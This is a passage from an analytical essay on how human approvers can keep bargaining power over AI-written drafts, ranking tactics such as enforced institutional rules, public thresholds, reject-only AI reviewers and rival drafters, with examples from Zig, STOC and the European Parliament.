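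The safest arrangement is to let the AI reject drafts but not accept them. The approver then keeps her own veto, as in treaty ratification, and can refuse an offer that the AI was too lenient to reject. STOC 2027 follows a weaker version of this principle by letting reviewers use AI while keeping them responsible for every decision.

An approver could also commit herself by using an AI reviewer. If it discards every offer above 0.4 before she sees it, she can't be tempted to accept 0.7, and a drafter with information about the filter has reason to propose 0.4. This works only if she can't easily switch the filter off and the drafter has no other way to reach her. Most people can change their own software settings in seconds, so someone else would probably have to control the filter.

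### Ranking the tactics

The table ranks the tactics from strongest to weakest according to the four tests. No experiment has compared all of them against the same AI drafter, so the order is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Tactic | Can the drafter see it? | Is it hard to undo? | Can people afford to reject? | Does anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution that enforces a public rule | Yes | Usually | Often, since the loss is spread over many people | Usually, but slowly |
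| Gatekeeper's own public threshold | If the drafter reads it | Partly | If there are other good proposals | Sometimes |
| Reputation of a large or organised customer | If the operator keeps records | Partly | If it can switch suppliers | Often |
| AI reviewer that can only reject | If people announce it | Not if its user controls it | It removes the effort of checking, but not the need for the draft | Uncertain |
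| Reputation of a single user | Rarely | No | Often for one draft | Rarely |

The institution ranks first because it combines a public threshold with a tougher delegate. The European Parliament did much the same when it adopted a rule that forced a vote and then rejected the Council's text. An AI reviewer ranks below an organised customer because it does not give the operator a new reason to offer more. It would rank higher if an independent body ran it under rules that users could not waive. An ordinary user can do little on her own, so she gains most by joining others or relying on an institution.

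### Lasting influence or a slower loss

The optimistic case is that many veto holders control something AI cannot supply by writing better drafts, so their power to refuse does not depend on being better than AI at the work. A company that wants its code accepted into Zig needs the agreement of Zig's maintainers, and a studio that wants a particular actor's likeness needs the actor's permission. STOC can insist that a human author explain a paper even if AI proved every theorem in it.

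The pessimistic case is that proposers will find ways around the veto while veto holders come to depend more on the proposals. Bun kept its own copy of Zig, and OpenAI published without a conference. Libreboot's maintainers could reject any change sent to them, but not the AI-written code in the software they depended on. Most of the open-source policies studied already allow AI-written code. The share was 78 percent in an earlier study of 118 policies and 83 percent in the later one, although the samples differ. If people grow more dependent on AI drafts, a threshold they can hold today may be too hard to hold in a few years.

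The pessimistic case seems stronger for small organisations that build on other people's work, and weaker for bodies whose approval has no substitute. Both cases depend mainly on the third test, whether people can withstand a rejection. They can publish a threshold or change their rules to make it harder to waive, but they can't withstand a rejection without a tolerable alternative.

A rival drafter can give the approver a better alternative than the status quo. Willison mentions the argument that a maintainer who receives an AI-written change could ask her own AI to solve the same problem instead. In the running example, suppose the approver can get a draft at 0.3 from a rival. She will then accept nothing above 0.5 from the original drafter, so she ends up 0.1 from her ideal point instead of 0.4. She needs no pledge, reputation or delegate to do this. But if the rival is the same model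 under another name, it may also offer her 0.8.
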